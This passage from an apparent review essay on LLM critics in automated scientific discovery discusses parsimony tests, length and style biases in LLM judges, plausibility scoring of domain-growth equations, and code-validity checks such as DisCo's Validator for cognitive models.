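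The formula helps least with identifying needless assumptions. GeCCo's winning learning model drops the parameter for people's tendency to repeat choices, which Rmus and colleagues say modellers often include mainly to improve fit. But it also adds a second set of estimates, for rewards the participant passed up. Whether these changes make the theory simpler depends on whether psychologists already need such estimates to explain other behaviour, and the choices in this task can't show whether they do.

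One experiment comes close to testing what a critic adds to BIC. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) scored candidate equations by BIC plus a small extra charge per coefficient. In one version, code gave the generator a fixed summary of the search, which listed poorly determined coefficients, unused variables and patterns in the errors. In another, every fifth LLM call went to a critic, which read similar diagnostics and suggested changes. With the same total number of calls, the critic did not improve the recovery of correct equations over the fixed summary. This counts against using an LLM to restate diagnostics that code has already computed. But the optimiser fitted the coefficients, so the experiment provides little evidence about typed-in constants.

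### Whether LLMs find the simplest hypothesis

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether LLMs produce simple explanations. They invented small worlds of made-up categories, hid some of the facts, and asked the LLM for hypotheses to explain a list of observations. In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, sorples are dropants, dropants are gompers, and Angela is a gomper. All three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy. An LLM gave that answer but added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows from it.

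An answer was weakly correct if it explained every observation and strongly correct if it matched the simplest set of hypotheses. Sun and Saparov also scored each answer's quality by dividing the average number of times its proofs use each hypothesis by the same average for the simplest set. For example, if the simplest set has three hypotheses and each is used three times, its average is 3. An answer with five hypotheses used ten times in total averages 2 and scores 0.67.

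On the easiest problems, the LLMs were right more than 80% of the time. When problems needed several hypotheses, adding a second level of categories lowered every model's accuracy below 50% except GPT-4o's, even though the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3, both since superseded, did better than an older Llama model. On easier problems, these two models explained the observations almost every time but found the simplest explanation (strong accuracy) noticeably less often. On harder problems, their strong accuracy fell more than their ability to explain the observations.

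The study also compared its quality score with the choices of three annotators with graduate degrees, who each picked the best and most concise of three explanations for 100 problems. The score matched the majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for guessing. Length is therefore a weak substitute for what people mean by a simple explanation.

Extra hypotheses like the dropant one resemble duplicated mechanisms in a scientific model. But these LLMs were writing explanations rather than judging them, and spotting a redundant hypothesis may be easier than avoiding one. The puzzles also had no noise, so the LLMs never had to decide whether a slightly better fit justified an extra parameter. The tests of judges described below don't cover that trade-off either. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could write fitted constants into known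 models, then count how many a critic finds and how many legitimate numbers it flags by mistake.

### Judges that favour longer answers

An LLM critic that prefers longer answers regardless of quality would judge parsimony poorly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLMs 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times longer but no better, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Length bias therefore varies by model, and a team could measure it before choosing a critic.

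People also favour longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the bias towards longer responses was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for humans. On questions about code, *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found that answer length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between LLM and human scores. Replacing a human reviewer with an LLM critic might therefore add less length bias than Soumik's largest figures suggest.

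Those studies scored prose. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding functions that never run changes how LLMs judge a program's correctness. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models. Adding eight, which made short Python programs more than five times as long, led Gemini 2.0 Flash to approve 53% of incorrect programs, up from 37%. It also approved more of the correct ones, so the padding made it more lenient overall. The model might have penalized the padding if its instructions had mentioned parsimony, and standard software tools can find unused functions anyway. The result matters more for a critic that gives one overall score, because padding could raise the marks for correctness while lowering those for simplicity.

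Text around the code can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left pairs of programs unchanged and varied the notes that accompanied them. Some notes, including those that presented one program as more thoroughly explained, greatly shifted the verdicts of two small open LLMs. Generated scientific models often come with comments that explain and defend them, so a critic checking for parsimony should probably see the code without comments first.

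The generator adds to the problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on LLM-written code, reports that such code tends to be longer than necessary. In one benchmark it covers, agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code usually became more verbose as they did. Instructions about quality improved the first versions but did not slow the later growth. GeCCo's generator also builds on its own best program, so asking it for simple models may not be enough. It would be sensible to add a length penalty computed by code, even if a critic is also used.

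## Theoretical plausibility

A short model that fits the data well can still describe something that doesn't happen. Reviewers therefore also check its theoretical plausibility, meaning whether it agrees with what is already known about the system.

Plausibility also covers limiting behaviour, which is what a model predicts when some quantity becomes very small or very large. A law for the size of a growing region should not give a negative radius at short times. Units must also be consistent, so an equation can't add seconds to volts unless a constant converts one into the other. Ordinary code can check much of this. It can plug in extreme values, and PySR has an option that heavily penalizes equations whose units don't match. An LLM critic would be most useful for judging mechanisms, because that takes knowledge of the field.

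Theory has sometimes predicted results well before experiments confirmed them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how automated discovery systems decide what to accept, gives examples from particle physics. Physicists proposed the charm quark because it made certain unwanted reactions cancel in their equations, and experimenters found it years later. A search guided only by fit to existing measurements would have had no basis for proposing it.

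### Fit, plausibility and explanation

A plausible mechanism may still be wrong. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that researchers tend to conflate when an LLM accounts for people's choices. Accurate forecasts of new choices support the claim that the LLM predicts behaviour. If readers or experts find its account coherent and consistent with theory, that supports the claim that it can write a plausible rationale. The claim that it has explained a decision needs evidence that its account matches what produced the decision.

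Wang gives the example of an LLM that predicts which gambles people accept and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The predictions may be good and the explanation a standard one, but a system that predicted the choices and then looked up a suitable textbook explanation would do equally well. To tell the two apart, a researcher could change the reference point from which people count gains and losses, and see whether their choices shift as loss aversion implies. People also produce empty rationales. Wang cites experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after the experimenters had secretly switched the outcome.

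By this standard, a plausibility score from an LLM critic or a human reviewer is evidence only that a model's rationale is plausible. In GeCCo's tallying test, the true rule and the LLM's version were both plausible, and only testing them on new problems could tell them apart.

Wang also considers the opposing view that accurate prediction plus a psychologically plausible rationale is enough for an explanation. The difference may not matter for forecasting choices in the same task, but it does when someone uses the model to predict what will happen after a change, because the two tallying rules then make different predictions.

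*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that LLM judges of scientific ideas respond to writing style as well as substance. A well-written defence could therefore raise a candidate's plausibility score without any change to its mechanism.

### A critic that chose the equation

Most of the systems described so far select candidates by a numerical score. In *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) selected them by an LLM's plausibility score. They studied a thin film of lead zirconate titanate, a ferroelectric material, which means it has a built-in electrical polarization that a voltage can flip. A region polarized in a single direction is called a domain. They wanted to know how the radius r of a flipped domain depends on the voltage V and duration t of the pulse that flips it.

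The experiment ran automatically:

1. A microscope tip applies a pulse of 1 to 10 volts for 0.01 to 10 seconds. The microscope images the flipped domain, and software computes the radius of a circle with the same area.
2. PySR searches for equations that give r in terms of V and t (symbolic regression, another name for equation discovery). It returns a set of candidates that trade accuracy against complexity.
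3. Google's Gemini, acting as the critic, receives the candidates, a rubric and a summary of known growth laws. It gives each equation a score from 0 to 10 and a short reason. Another LLM had compiled the summary, and nobody edited it.
4. The equation with the highest score becomes the working hypothesis. A statistical model of its errors then picks five new pulses, favouring conditions where the equation fits badly or where its error is uncertain.

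The team started with five random pulses and ran ten rounds, for 55 measurements in total. The final candidates included these, with Slautin and colleagues' reading of each:

| Equation | Physical reading |
|---|---|
| r = 0.035 | The average radius, with no physical content |
| r = 0.0067V | At best a simplified equilibrium law, since it ignores time |
| r = (0.00052t + 0.0058)V | Growth at a constant rate, which standard models rarely predict |
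| r = (0.00194√t + 0.00493)V | Resembles growth limited by the movement of screening charges |
| r = (0.000786 log t + 0.00781)V | Resembles creep, in which the domain's edge advances ever more slowly |

PySR's own rule for picking a winner chose r = 0.0067V. The rule first discards every equation whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest error found. It then scores each remaining equation by how much it improves on the next simpler one:

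score = −(change in log error) / (change in complexity)

Suppose the constant equation has an error of 1.00, the voltage-only law 0.30 and the logarithmic law 0.22. These errors are invented, but the equations' complexities, which count constants, variables and operations, really are 1, 3 and 8. The voltage-only law scores 1.20/2 = 0.60 and the logarithmic law scores 0.31/5 = 0.06, so the voltage-only law wins easily. This rule tends to select the first big improvement, even if a later, smaller one is real.

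The rule can also choose an equation that is too complex. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which presents an LLM-driven search for programs, describes seven runs across several systems in which the candidates included an exactly correct equation but the rule chose one with negligible extra terms. In five of them, the exact equation was the simplest candidate, so it had no simpler neighbour to improve on and scored zero. On one problem, the rule chose an equation of complexity 16 over an exact one of complexity 10 because their errors differed by about 0.1%, a difference due only to numerical rounding.

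Gemini gave the voltage-only law 2 out of 10 and the logarithmic law 8, the highest score of any candidate. Its stated reason for the 8 was that logarithmic growth is a known signature of creep. As a domain grows, its edge moves away from the tip into a weaker field, so the growth slows. The logarithmic law predicts that a 10-second pulse produces a domain about 2.3 times as wide as a 0.01-second pulse of the same voltage, while the voltage-only law predicts the same width for both.

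### What the prompt had already decided

The voltage-only law scored 2, the highest score it could get. The first physics rule in Gemini's prompt, "Must depend on BOTH t and V", caps any constant or single-variable equation at 2. The researchers had therefore already rejected this law, which PySR preferred, when they wrote the rule. A line of ordinary code that checks whether the equation contains t would also have rejected it.

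Gemini had more freedom in choosing among the three laws that include time, but here too it had help. The prompt named logarithmic growth as a recognized type of behaviour, and the summary contained a formula much like the winning one, which Gemini cited in its reasoning. Its score of 8 therefore shows that it could match an equation to a description it had been given. That is useful to a reviewer, but it is weak evidence that Gemini could judge a mechanism its instructions had not described.

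The study also does not compare the critic's choice with the lowest-error equation containing both variables, which would isolate the critic's contribution. Even BIC might have selected an equation with both variables without the critic, because it accounts for the number of measurements, unlike PySR's rule. With 55 measurements and normally distributed errors, BIC favours one extra parameter if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about 7%. Slautin and colleagues describe the improvement from adding time as comparatively modest, but it could easily have exceeded 7%.

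In each round, they took the equation with the lowest error, the one PySR's rule selected and the one Gemini scored highest, and measured how well each predicted later pulses. On the data already collected, the lowest-error equation fit best by definition, Gemini's choice came second and PySR's came last. On later measurements, Gemini's choices and the lowest-error equations predicted about equally well on average, but the accuracy of Gemini's choices varied less from round to round. In several rounds, Gemini's choice was clearly better.

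Slautin and colleagues warn against treating this as rigorous validation. The later points were not a random sample, fewer of them remained after each round, and none lay outside the original range of voltages and durations. The sampling probably made the test harder for Gemini, because the system searched for points where Gemini's choice fitted badly. Choosing by plausibility seems to have reduced accuracy on this film only slightly, if at all.

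The winning law also resembles the result of a 2023 study of a different ferroelectric, barium titanate, in which experts wrote the candidate laws in advance and one with logarithmic growth won. Gemini's preference does not independently support that result, because its summary described such laws. PySR did not use the summary, so the logarithmic law among its candidates is stronger evidence.

### When a limiting case looks like a mistake

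Slautin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule requiring both variables may penalize valid limiting cases. If a domain stops growing at a size set by the voltage, and the pulses are long enough for it to reach that size, a voltage-only law is correct. Gemini's assessment included the possibility that r = 0.0067V described an equilibrium size, but the rule still required a low score. For a film that reached equilibrium within a hundredth of a second, the same critic would have chosen a law with a spurious time term over the correct one.

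The winning law also has a limit, since it gives an impossible negative radius below about 0.00005 seconds. Gemini noted this but judged it unimportant, which is reasonable because the shortest pulse was 200 times longer. The rubric, however, gave the other equation no credit for possibly being right within a narrower range. A better rubric would have the critic state the conditions under which each equation should hold, then score it under those conditions.

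The rubric did not mention units. After the first five measurements, PySR's rule picked an equation that adds t directly to V, so the units match only if t is multiplied by a hidden constant of one volt per second. Slautin and colleagues list dimensional analysis among the formal checks that could replace some of the rubric's rules of thumb.

An experiment could settle much of this better than a score. The three laws that include time predict fairly similar radii within the tested range but diverge quickly beyond it. For a 100-second pulse, the square-root law predicts a domain about twice as wide as the logarithmic law does, and the constant-rate law predicts one about five times as wide. If the domain had stopped growing, that would favour an equilibrium law. Wang asks for this kind of evidence, and a critic that proposed the 100-second pulse would have been more useful than one that gave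 a score of 8.

### Convincing explanations with the wrong labels

A critic should notice when a fluent explanation is about the wrong thing. *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) tested this with a system called MARICL. Its LLM agents look at the cases that a simple statistical model predicts worst, then write a formula to correct the errors and a short explanation of the mechanism. One task was to use the concentrations of ingredients in a test-tube reaction to predict how much protein it produces. MARICL's usual explanation was that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, boost each other's effect, which agrees with published biochemistry.

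The researchers then shuffled the ingredient names and left the numbers alone. In one run, the column labelled NAD held folinic acid, and the one labelled spermidine held HEPES, a buffer. MARICL again reported that NAD and spermidine boost each other, so its explanation came largely from the labels. Its formula still explained more of the variation than the simple model did, 49% compared with 41%. The figure was 57% with neutral names such as "feat_0" and 65% with the correct names.

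Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the formulas and explanations from 1 to 5. Average plausibility was 3.9 for the normal items and 2.4 for those with shuffled names. Readability barely moved, from 4.3 to 4.2. This is encouraging, because it suggests that LLM judges can tell a readable explanation from a believable one. But the 3.9 is an average over 40 items from eight data sets, and the 2.4 comes from ten items on the protein task alone, so some of the drop may reflect the task. The judges also agreed with one another less on plausibility than on readability. (The section on conflicting criteria covers how far experts agree on validity rubrics.)

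On a larger set of 100 items with shuffled names, the individual judges flagged between 55 and 69 as inconsistent with the true ingredients, and two non-expert human raters flagged 80. These counts don't show who judged better, because there is no count of false alarms on correctly labelled items. Only three of the original five runs produced explanations that contradicted the true ingredients. If the larger set is similar, about 60 of the 100 items were wrong, and the human raters flagged some sound ones. Rezaei and Krishnan also think the raters may have flagged too many.

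The same two raters scored 230 ordinary items and gave an average plausibility of 3.6, close to the judges' 3.9. Those items concerned incomes, high-school social life and the classification of animals, and none involved biochemistry. Rezaei and Krishnan say that these scores measure whether explanations seem plausible to readers, and that experts would need to check whether they are correct. A judge can catch swapped labels only if it knows what each column really contains, but when a real data set has a labelling error, the critic usually sees the same wrong labels as the generator.

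Another of their experiments suggests that a high plausibility score guarantees little. They applied the correction formulas learned from one batch of protein reactions, unchanged, to other batches, some made with the same recipe and some with a different one. They did the same with two methods that don't use an LLM, PySR and a type of additive model called EBM. The table shows the judges' plausibility scores and the share of tests in which each method's corrections improved on the simple model.

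| Method | Plausibility (1–5) | Same recipe | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARICL | 3.9 | 95.3% | 2.7% |
| EBM | 2.6 | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| PySR | 1.8 | 62.1% | 13.5% |

The corrections rated most plausible were the most reliable under familiar conditions but the least reliable under new ones. This comparison is rough, because the plausibility scores cover all eight data sets, and a correct mechanism can fail this kind of test if its frozen coefficients no longer apply. Still, scientists want a mechanism partly because it should hold when conditions change, and the judges' scores did not predict which corrections would hold.

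### Correct theories that look wrong

An LLM learns what is plausible mostly from published work, so it may reject a correct theory that contradicts that work. People have made this mistake too. In 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman passed electrons through an alloy and saw a diffraction pattern with sharp spots and tenfold symmetry. The sharp spots indicated an orderly crystal. But crystallographers defined a crystal as a repeating arrangement of atoms, and no repeating arrangement can have tenfold symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons cannot tile a floor without gaps.

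Linus Pauling, who had already won two Nobel Prizes, argued that the pattern came from twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and appear to have a forbidden symmetry. His objection was sensible, because twinning was common and well understood, but it was wrong. The atoms in Shechtman's alloy have an orderly arrangement that never repeats, a structure now called a quasicrystal. Other researchers confirmed the pattern with X-rays once they had larger samples, crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

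A rubric written in 1982 could easily have included a rule that a crystal's structure must repeat, with scores capped at 2 for any structure that didn't. That rule would have looked as reasonable as the rule that domain growth must depend on time.

Asking a present-day LLM about quasicrystals is a poor test, because its training data includes the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tried to avoid this problem by renaming the terms. The researchers gave an open LLM with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival accounts, three from history and two invented, and asked which account in each pair reinterpreted the existing concepts. The LLM was right 87% of the time with the real names but 48% of the time with every term renamed, and guessing would give 50%. On quasicrystals against twinning, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy stayed at 100% only for relativity, because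 its algebra is recognizable under any names.

The LLM seems to have recalled the answers from memory. The experiment is small, though, and current LLMs are much stronger. Renaming also removes the knowledge needed to judge plausibility, so a physicist might do no better. Still, the result means that a critic's success on famous cases is weak evidence of how it would treat a new theory. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) similarly found that when LLMs propose laws themselves, they reproduce known laws from memory and struggle with novel structure.

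Research on LLMs as reviewers offers more direct evidence of conservatism. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open LLMs review scientific papers and, for a subset, compared the scores with a disruption index. The index is high when later work cites a paper but not the earlier work that paper built on, which suggests the paper replaced it. Human reviewers gave slightly lower scores to more disruptive papers, with a correlation of −0.09. For gpt-oss-120b, the LLM with the strongest effect, the correlation was −0.21. LLMs also tended to give more conventional papers higher scores, while human reviewers gave them lower ones. These correlations are weak, and a disruptive paper is not necessarily correct, but they are consistent with the objection.

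The same LLMs typically scored papers 3 to 5 points above human reviewers on a ten-point scale. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found the same leniency towards hypotheses. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that LLMs had written from the scientists' own recent papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. LLM judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, including ones the scientists rated harshly. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. Their ratings agreed most with the scientists' on how likely a hypothesis was to be true, but no correlation exceeded 0.35.

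So an LLM critic with no firm rules will probably reject too few candidates. A model search can still lose unfamiliar candidates, because the ranking matters more than the score. If the critic gives a conventional candidate 8 and an unfamiliar one 7, both scores are high, but a search that keeps only the best will drop the unfamiliar one. Outright rejection is more likely to come from written rules, as it did for the voltage-only law.

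Human reviewers are not neutral. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists preferred probable and familiar hypotheses, and a hypothesis's perceived probability influenced their willingness to pursue it more than twice as strongly as its novelty. But scientists disagree, so one group may support an idea that another dismisses. If many laboratories used the same critic, they would tend to dismiss the same ideas.

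The generator may narrow the search before a critic evaluates any theories. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a very small language model produced statements about a moving Earth less often after further training on Earth-centred astronomy. However, familiar training data does not necessarily rule out unusual theories. AutoCog, for example, has recovered unconventional strategies (see the section on handing over human review).

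A low plausibility score is most useful for raising the amount of evidence a theory needs before it is accepted. Suppose a critic thinks a familiar theory is 100 times as likely as an unfamiliar one. A measurement that is 1,000 times as probable under the unfamiliar theory should then shift the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the unfamiliar theory. The microscopy system could not make this adjustment because it chose its working hypothesis by Gemini's score alone. An equation capped at 2 would lose to any rival with a higher score, however well the equation predicted the next measurements.

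## Code quality and structural validity

A plausible mechanism is not useful if the code computes something else. Human reviewers judge a candidate model's code on three qualities. Readable code is easy for another person to follow and change. Correct code runs without mistakes such as choice probabilities that add up to more than 1. Faithful code implements the theory its author states. Readable code can still be incorrect, unfaithful or both. Correctness includes structural validity, which means that the code follows the logic of the task. A model that uses a participant's choice to predict that same choice is structurally invalid, even if it fits the data well.

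A bug in a scientific model changes the theory being tested, because the predictions come from the code, not the description. Suppose a programmer's code for the slot-machine model updates both machines' estimates after every play, instead of only the chosen machine's. If both estimates start at 0.5, they stay equal, and the model gives each machine a 50% chance on every trial, whatever α and β are. The code runs and the optimiser returns a value for each parameter, but the fit is no better than chance. A researcher who trusted the code would reject the Rescorla–Wagner rule without having tested it.

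### A bug that improves the score

Other bugs make a model look better than it is. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices, 60 of option A and 40 of option B. If a model gives each option a fixed probability, its log-likelihood is

ln L = 60 ln p(A) + 40 ln p(B)

Suppose the data contain 60 outcomes of A and 40 of B. A proper model with p(A) = 0.6 and p(B) = 0.4 has a log-likelihood of −67.3, the best that fixed probabilities can achieve. If the code adds a bonus to the probabilities after normalising them, it might produce p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.6. These sum to an impossible 1.3, but the formula still returns a log-likelihood of −41.8. With the same number of parameters, BIC falls by 51 points, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 billion to 1 in favour of the broken model. If the bonus were a free parameter, the optimiser would raise it further. Testing on held-out data would not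 reveal the error, because the same faulty code scores those data too.

One line of code that checks that the probabilities sum to one would catch this bug. Without that check, a search that keeps the model with the lowest BIC will tend to keep the bug.

### The checks in DisCo

Kwon and colleagues, who reran GeCCo on three tasks, did so to compare it with their own system, DisCo (Discovery of Interpretable Symbolic Cognitive Models). In DisCo, an LLM repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, producing 200 candidates per run. Before fitting a candidate, a component called the Validator runs four programmatic checks, meaning tests in ordinary code whose results don't depend on an LLM's opinion:

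1. **Determinism.** The same data and parameters must always give the same predictions. One candidate drew a random number to decide whether the participant was exploring, so its score depended partly on luck.
2. **Independence of action.** The predicted probability of a choice must not depend on that choice.
3. **No future peeking.** The Validator picks trials at random, corrupts the data that come after them, and confirms that the predictions for those trials stay the same.
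4. **No negative indexing.** In Python, position −1 in a list means the last item. Code that looks up "the previous choice" on the first trial therefore gets the participant's final choice.

One candidate that broke the second rule added a bonus to the value of the option the participant was about to choose, and then computed the choice probabilities. If two options have equal values and β is 5, a bonus of 1 raises the predicted probability of the observed choice from 50% to 99%. A code comment labels this step "Add optimism bias", which makes it sound like a psychological mechanism.

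DisCo also uses a fixed function to calculate the likelihood, which GeCCo leaves to the LLM. The LLM in DisCo writes only the choice probabilities. This would not stop the bug in the example above, since a fixed function would still calculate a likelihood from 0.7 and 0.6. DisCo's prompt therefore also requires the probabilities to sum to 1 and includes a warning that the system validates their structure.

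The last component, the Cleaner, uses statistics to find redundant parameters. It flags any two parameters whose fitted values correlate above 0.9 across participants, and any parameter that barely varies from person to person. An LLM then receives the code with instructions to remove or merge only the flagged parameters and leave the core logic alone. The simpler version replaces the original if its BIC is comparable.

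This division of labour is sensible, but the statistics can be misleading. Two parameters may correlate because they have the same effect in the model, or because people who learn fast also choose consistently. Simulating data with known parameter values and trying to recover them, as Wilson and Collins recommend, would help to distinguish the two cases. The LLM could also replace a flagged parameter with a hard-coded constant (see the section on parsimony), and none of the four checks would detect it.

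### Valid models and better fit

All 15 DisCo runs ended in a valid model, against 9 of 15 for GeCCo. DisCo's perfect record is unsurprising, because validity was defined largely by rules that DisCo enforces during the search. GeCCo's six failures are more informative. Across the three tasks, GeCCo generated about 3,000 candidates, of which 323 used the choice they were supposed to predict, 162 were non-deterministic, 104 computed the likelihood wrongly and 63 used future data. Some of these flawed candidates had the best BIC in their runs.

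The checks made the models valid, but there is no strong evidence that they made them fit better. Kwon and colleagues first fitted each final model to the first half of a participant's trials and computed BIC, where lower is better, on the second half. DisCo scores candidates the same way during its search, and it had the lower average on all three tasks. On the memory task, where people say whether they have seen a word before, GeCCo's valid models averaged 838 and DisCo's averaged 56. Random guessing would score about 69, so GeCCo's models gave very low probabilities to some of the responses people made. Kwon and colleagues then fitted and scored the models on all the trials, as GeCCo does. The two systems tied on planning and learning, and GeCCo did better on memory, with 77 against DisCo's 90. DisCo's memory models even did worse than the textbook model they started from, which scored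 84.

Kwon and colleagues removed components one at a time on the planning task to see what each contributed. In this task, a first choice usually leads to one of two second-stage states, each with its own pair of options. The search started from either a "model-free" model, which only learns from rewards, or a hybrid that also plans ahead. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the BIC over five runs.

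| Validator | Cleaner | Model-free start | Hybrid start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 221.2 ± 1.8 | 221.3 ± 2.8 |
| Yes | No | 218.1 ± 3.2 | 222.3 ± 4.1 |
| No | Yes | 199.4 ± 38.1 | 195.1 ± 33.3 |
| No | No | 158.4 ± 65.5 | 224.5 ± 3.5 |

Without either component, the five runs from the model-free start scored 208, 37, 210, 194 and 143. Lower scores are meant to be better, but the low scores here suggest invalid models. A score of 37 means that the model typically gave more than 90% probability to what people chose, compared with about 60% for the valid models, and people are not that predictable in this task. In the same condition, 17.8% of the accepted candidates were non-deterministic and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting.

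Kwon and colleagues credit the Cleaner with keeping the search stable, but scores varied widely with the Cleaner alone and hardly at all with the Validator alone. The last cell of the table shows that an unchecked search can also turn out fine, at least over five runs.

### Links to age and IQ

A model's parameters should measure something about people, so Kwon and colleagues tested whether the fitted values correlated with age, IQ and questionnaire scores. In all five runs of the full system from the hybrid start, the parameter for planning ahead was lower in older participants (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and higher in those with higher IQ (0.12 to 0.19). Participants with higher IQ also followed their value estimates more closely. Earlier research had found similar patterns. The model that scored 37 had no significant correlations, and in another unvalidated run the correlation between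 IQ and following one's value estimates changed sign.

This weakly supports the Validator. The correlations are small, and the planning parameter was already in the starting model. That parameter also kept its links to age and IQ in four of the five runs without the Validator. On the learning task, only one of the five full runs had any significant link, and that run's BIC was identical to the starting model's, so the search had probably returned the starting model unchanged. The best new learning model had no significant links.

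### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

DisCo's prompt includes an instruction to use as few parameters as possible. Removing that instruction raised the mean BIC from 221.2 to 224.6, which is within the variation between runs. Removing other parts of the prompt had even less effect. The Validator and Cleaner stayed on throughout, so these results show only that the prompt's wording adds little when those checks are in place.

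The prompt also forbids random numbers, but many candidates were non-deterministic when the Validator was off. The generator was Qwen2.5-32B, an old and fairly small LLM. A current LLM would probably follow the instruction more often. But the safeguard that worked was ordinary code, and no LLM critic judged whether a model was valid.

People chose the rules that this code enforces, and those rules affect which theories the search can find. For the memory task, DisCo barred models from using a participant's earlier answers. GeCCo had no such rule, and its final models, which DisCo could not have proposed, let each answer shift the threshold for the next. These models scored best on all the trials together but failed badly on the split halves, so it is unclear whether they captured a real effect. The third check may also be too narrow, because as the paper describes it, it corrupts only later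 trials. A model might therefore pass while using the second-stage state to predict the first choice of the same trial, although that state reveals the choice 70% of the time.

### Code that runs but implements another theory

*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), a study of LLM-written quantum solvers, suggests that as LLMs improve, the main difficulty moves from getting code to run to getting the science right. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured this for MOOSE, a program that simulates physical systems such as heat flow. They gave LLMs 220 problem descriptions and compared the resulting input files with ones written by experts. Depending on the LLM, 41% to 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. Among newer LLMs, tested slightly differently, the figure was 68% for GPT-6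 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. When the researchers simulated a subset of the files, 56 of 63 faulty files gave answers more than 1% off, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check.

Ordinary code found these faults. A MOOSE file lists the terms of its equations one by one, so a program can read the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. Song and colleagues tested their program on altered expert files. It accepted all 962 changes that left the physics unchanged and flagged 1,286 of the 1,313 that altered it. It marked the other 27 as unresolved or impossible to reconstruct rather than accepting them.

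However, the program needs a correct statement of the intended equations. When that statement came from an LLM's own reading of the request, three of the seven LLMs tested did worse with the program's feedback than when they checked their own work. The program correctly reported that the file disagreed with the statement, but the statement was wrong, so the LLM introduced errors into a correct file. Correcting the statement made the feedback useful again. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent asked to implement a published model tends to copy the errors in the model's description.

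Cognitive models are harder to check this way because they are free-form Python with no standard list of terms. A person or an LLM has to compare the code with a theory written in words.

### How well LLMs find faults in code

Current LLMs are very good at judging whether a short program meets a written requirement. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six LLMs on this task, mostly small and cheap ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked for a verdict alone, and 5.9% when also asked to explain the fault and fix it. At those rates, a critic screening thirty sound candidates would wrongly discard one or two.

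Those figures reflect extensive corrections to the answer key. At first the LLMs seemed to reject 10.6% and 16.0% of correct programs, but many of the rejected programs turned out to be wrong. Farrag eventually found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit against the best available tests. In one of the benchmarks, the released code never called the tests, so 252 buggy programs had "passed". Programmatic checks can have bugs too, and here the LLMs' objections helped expose the errors.

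The study replicated Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had found far more false alarms. With the original scoring, the earlier LLMs rejected an average of 60.7% of supposedly correct programs when asked to explain and fix, while Farrag's rejected 20.3%. Newer LLMs are the obvious explanation, but the settings also changed. Older results on LLM judges of code may therefore be too pessimistic, though one may still matter. Crupi and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every LLM judge tested underestimated the correctness of code written by people. A critic with that bias would favour generated models over published ones.

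LLMs do worse when they have to check code against a scientific paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases in which a paper's code did not match its description of the method. The best LLMs found 46.7% of them. Missed mismatches were a bigger problem than false alarms. When the researchers checked a sample of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports that weren't on their list, 94% were correct. The LLMs had most trouble with steps in the code that the paper left out. An undeclared bonus or constant in a model search would be a fault of this kind.

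*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by having some agents look for each of the paper's claims in the code, while others looked for each important step of the code in the paper. With GPT-5.4, this found 80.4% of the mismatches, up from 58.7% for a single agent, and precision stayed above 90%. Liu and colleagues still want people to make the final judgement. A one-page cognitive model should be easier to check than these cases, which typically involved tens of thousands of words of text and code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that performance fell as the input grew. But in a model search, the description often consists of the generator's own comments, which may be vague or wrong.

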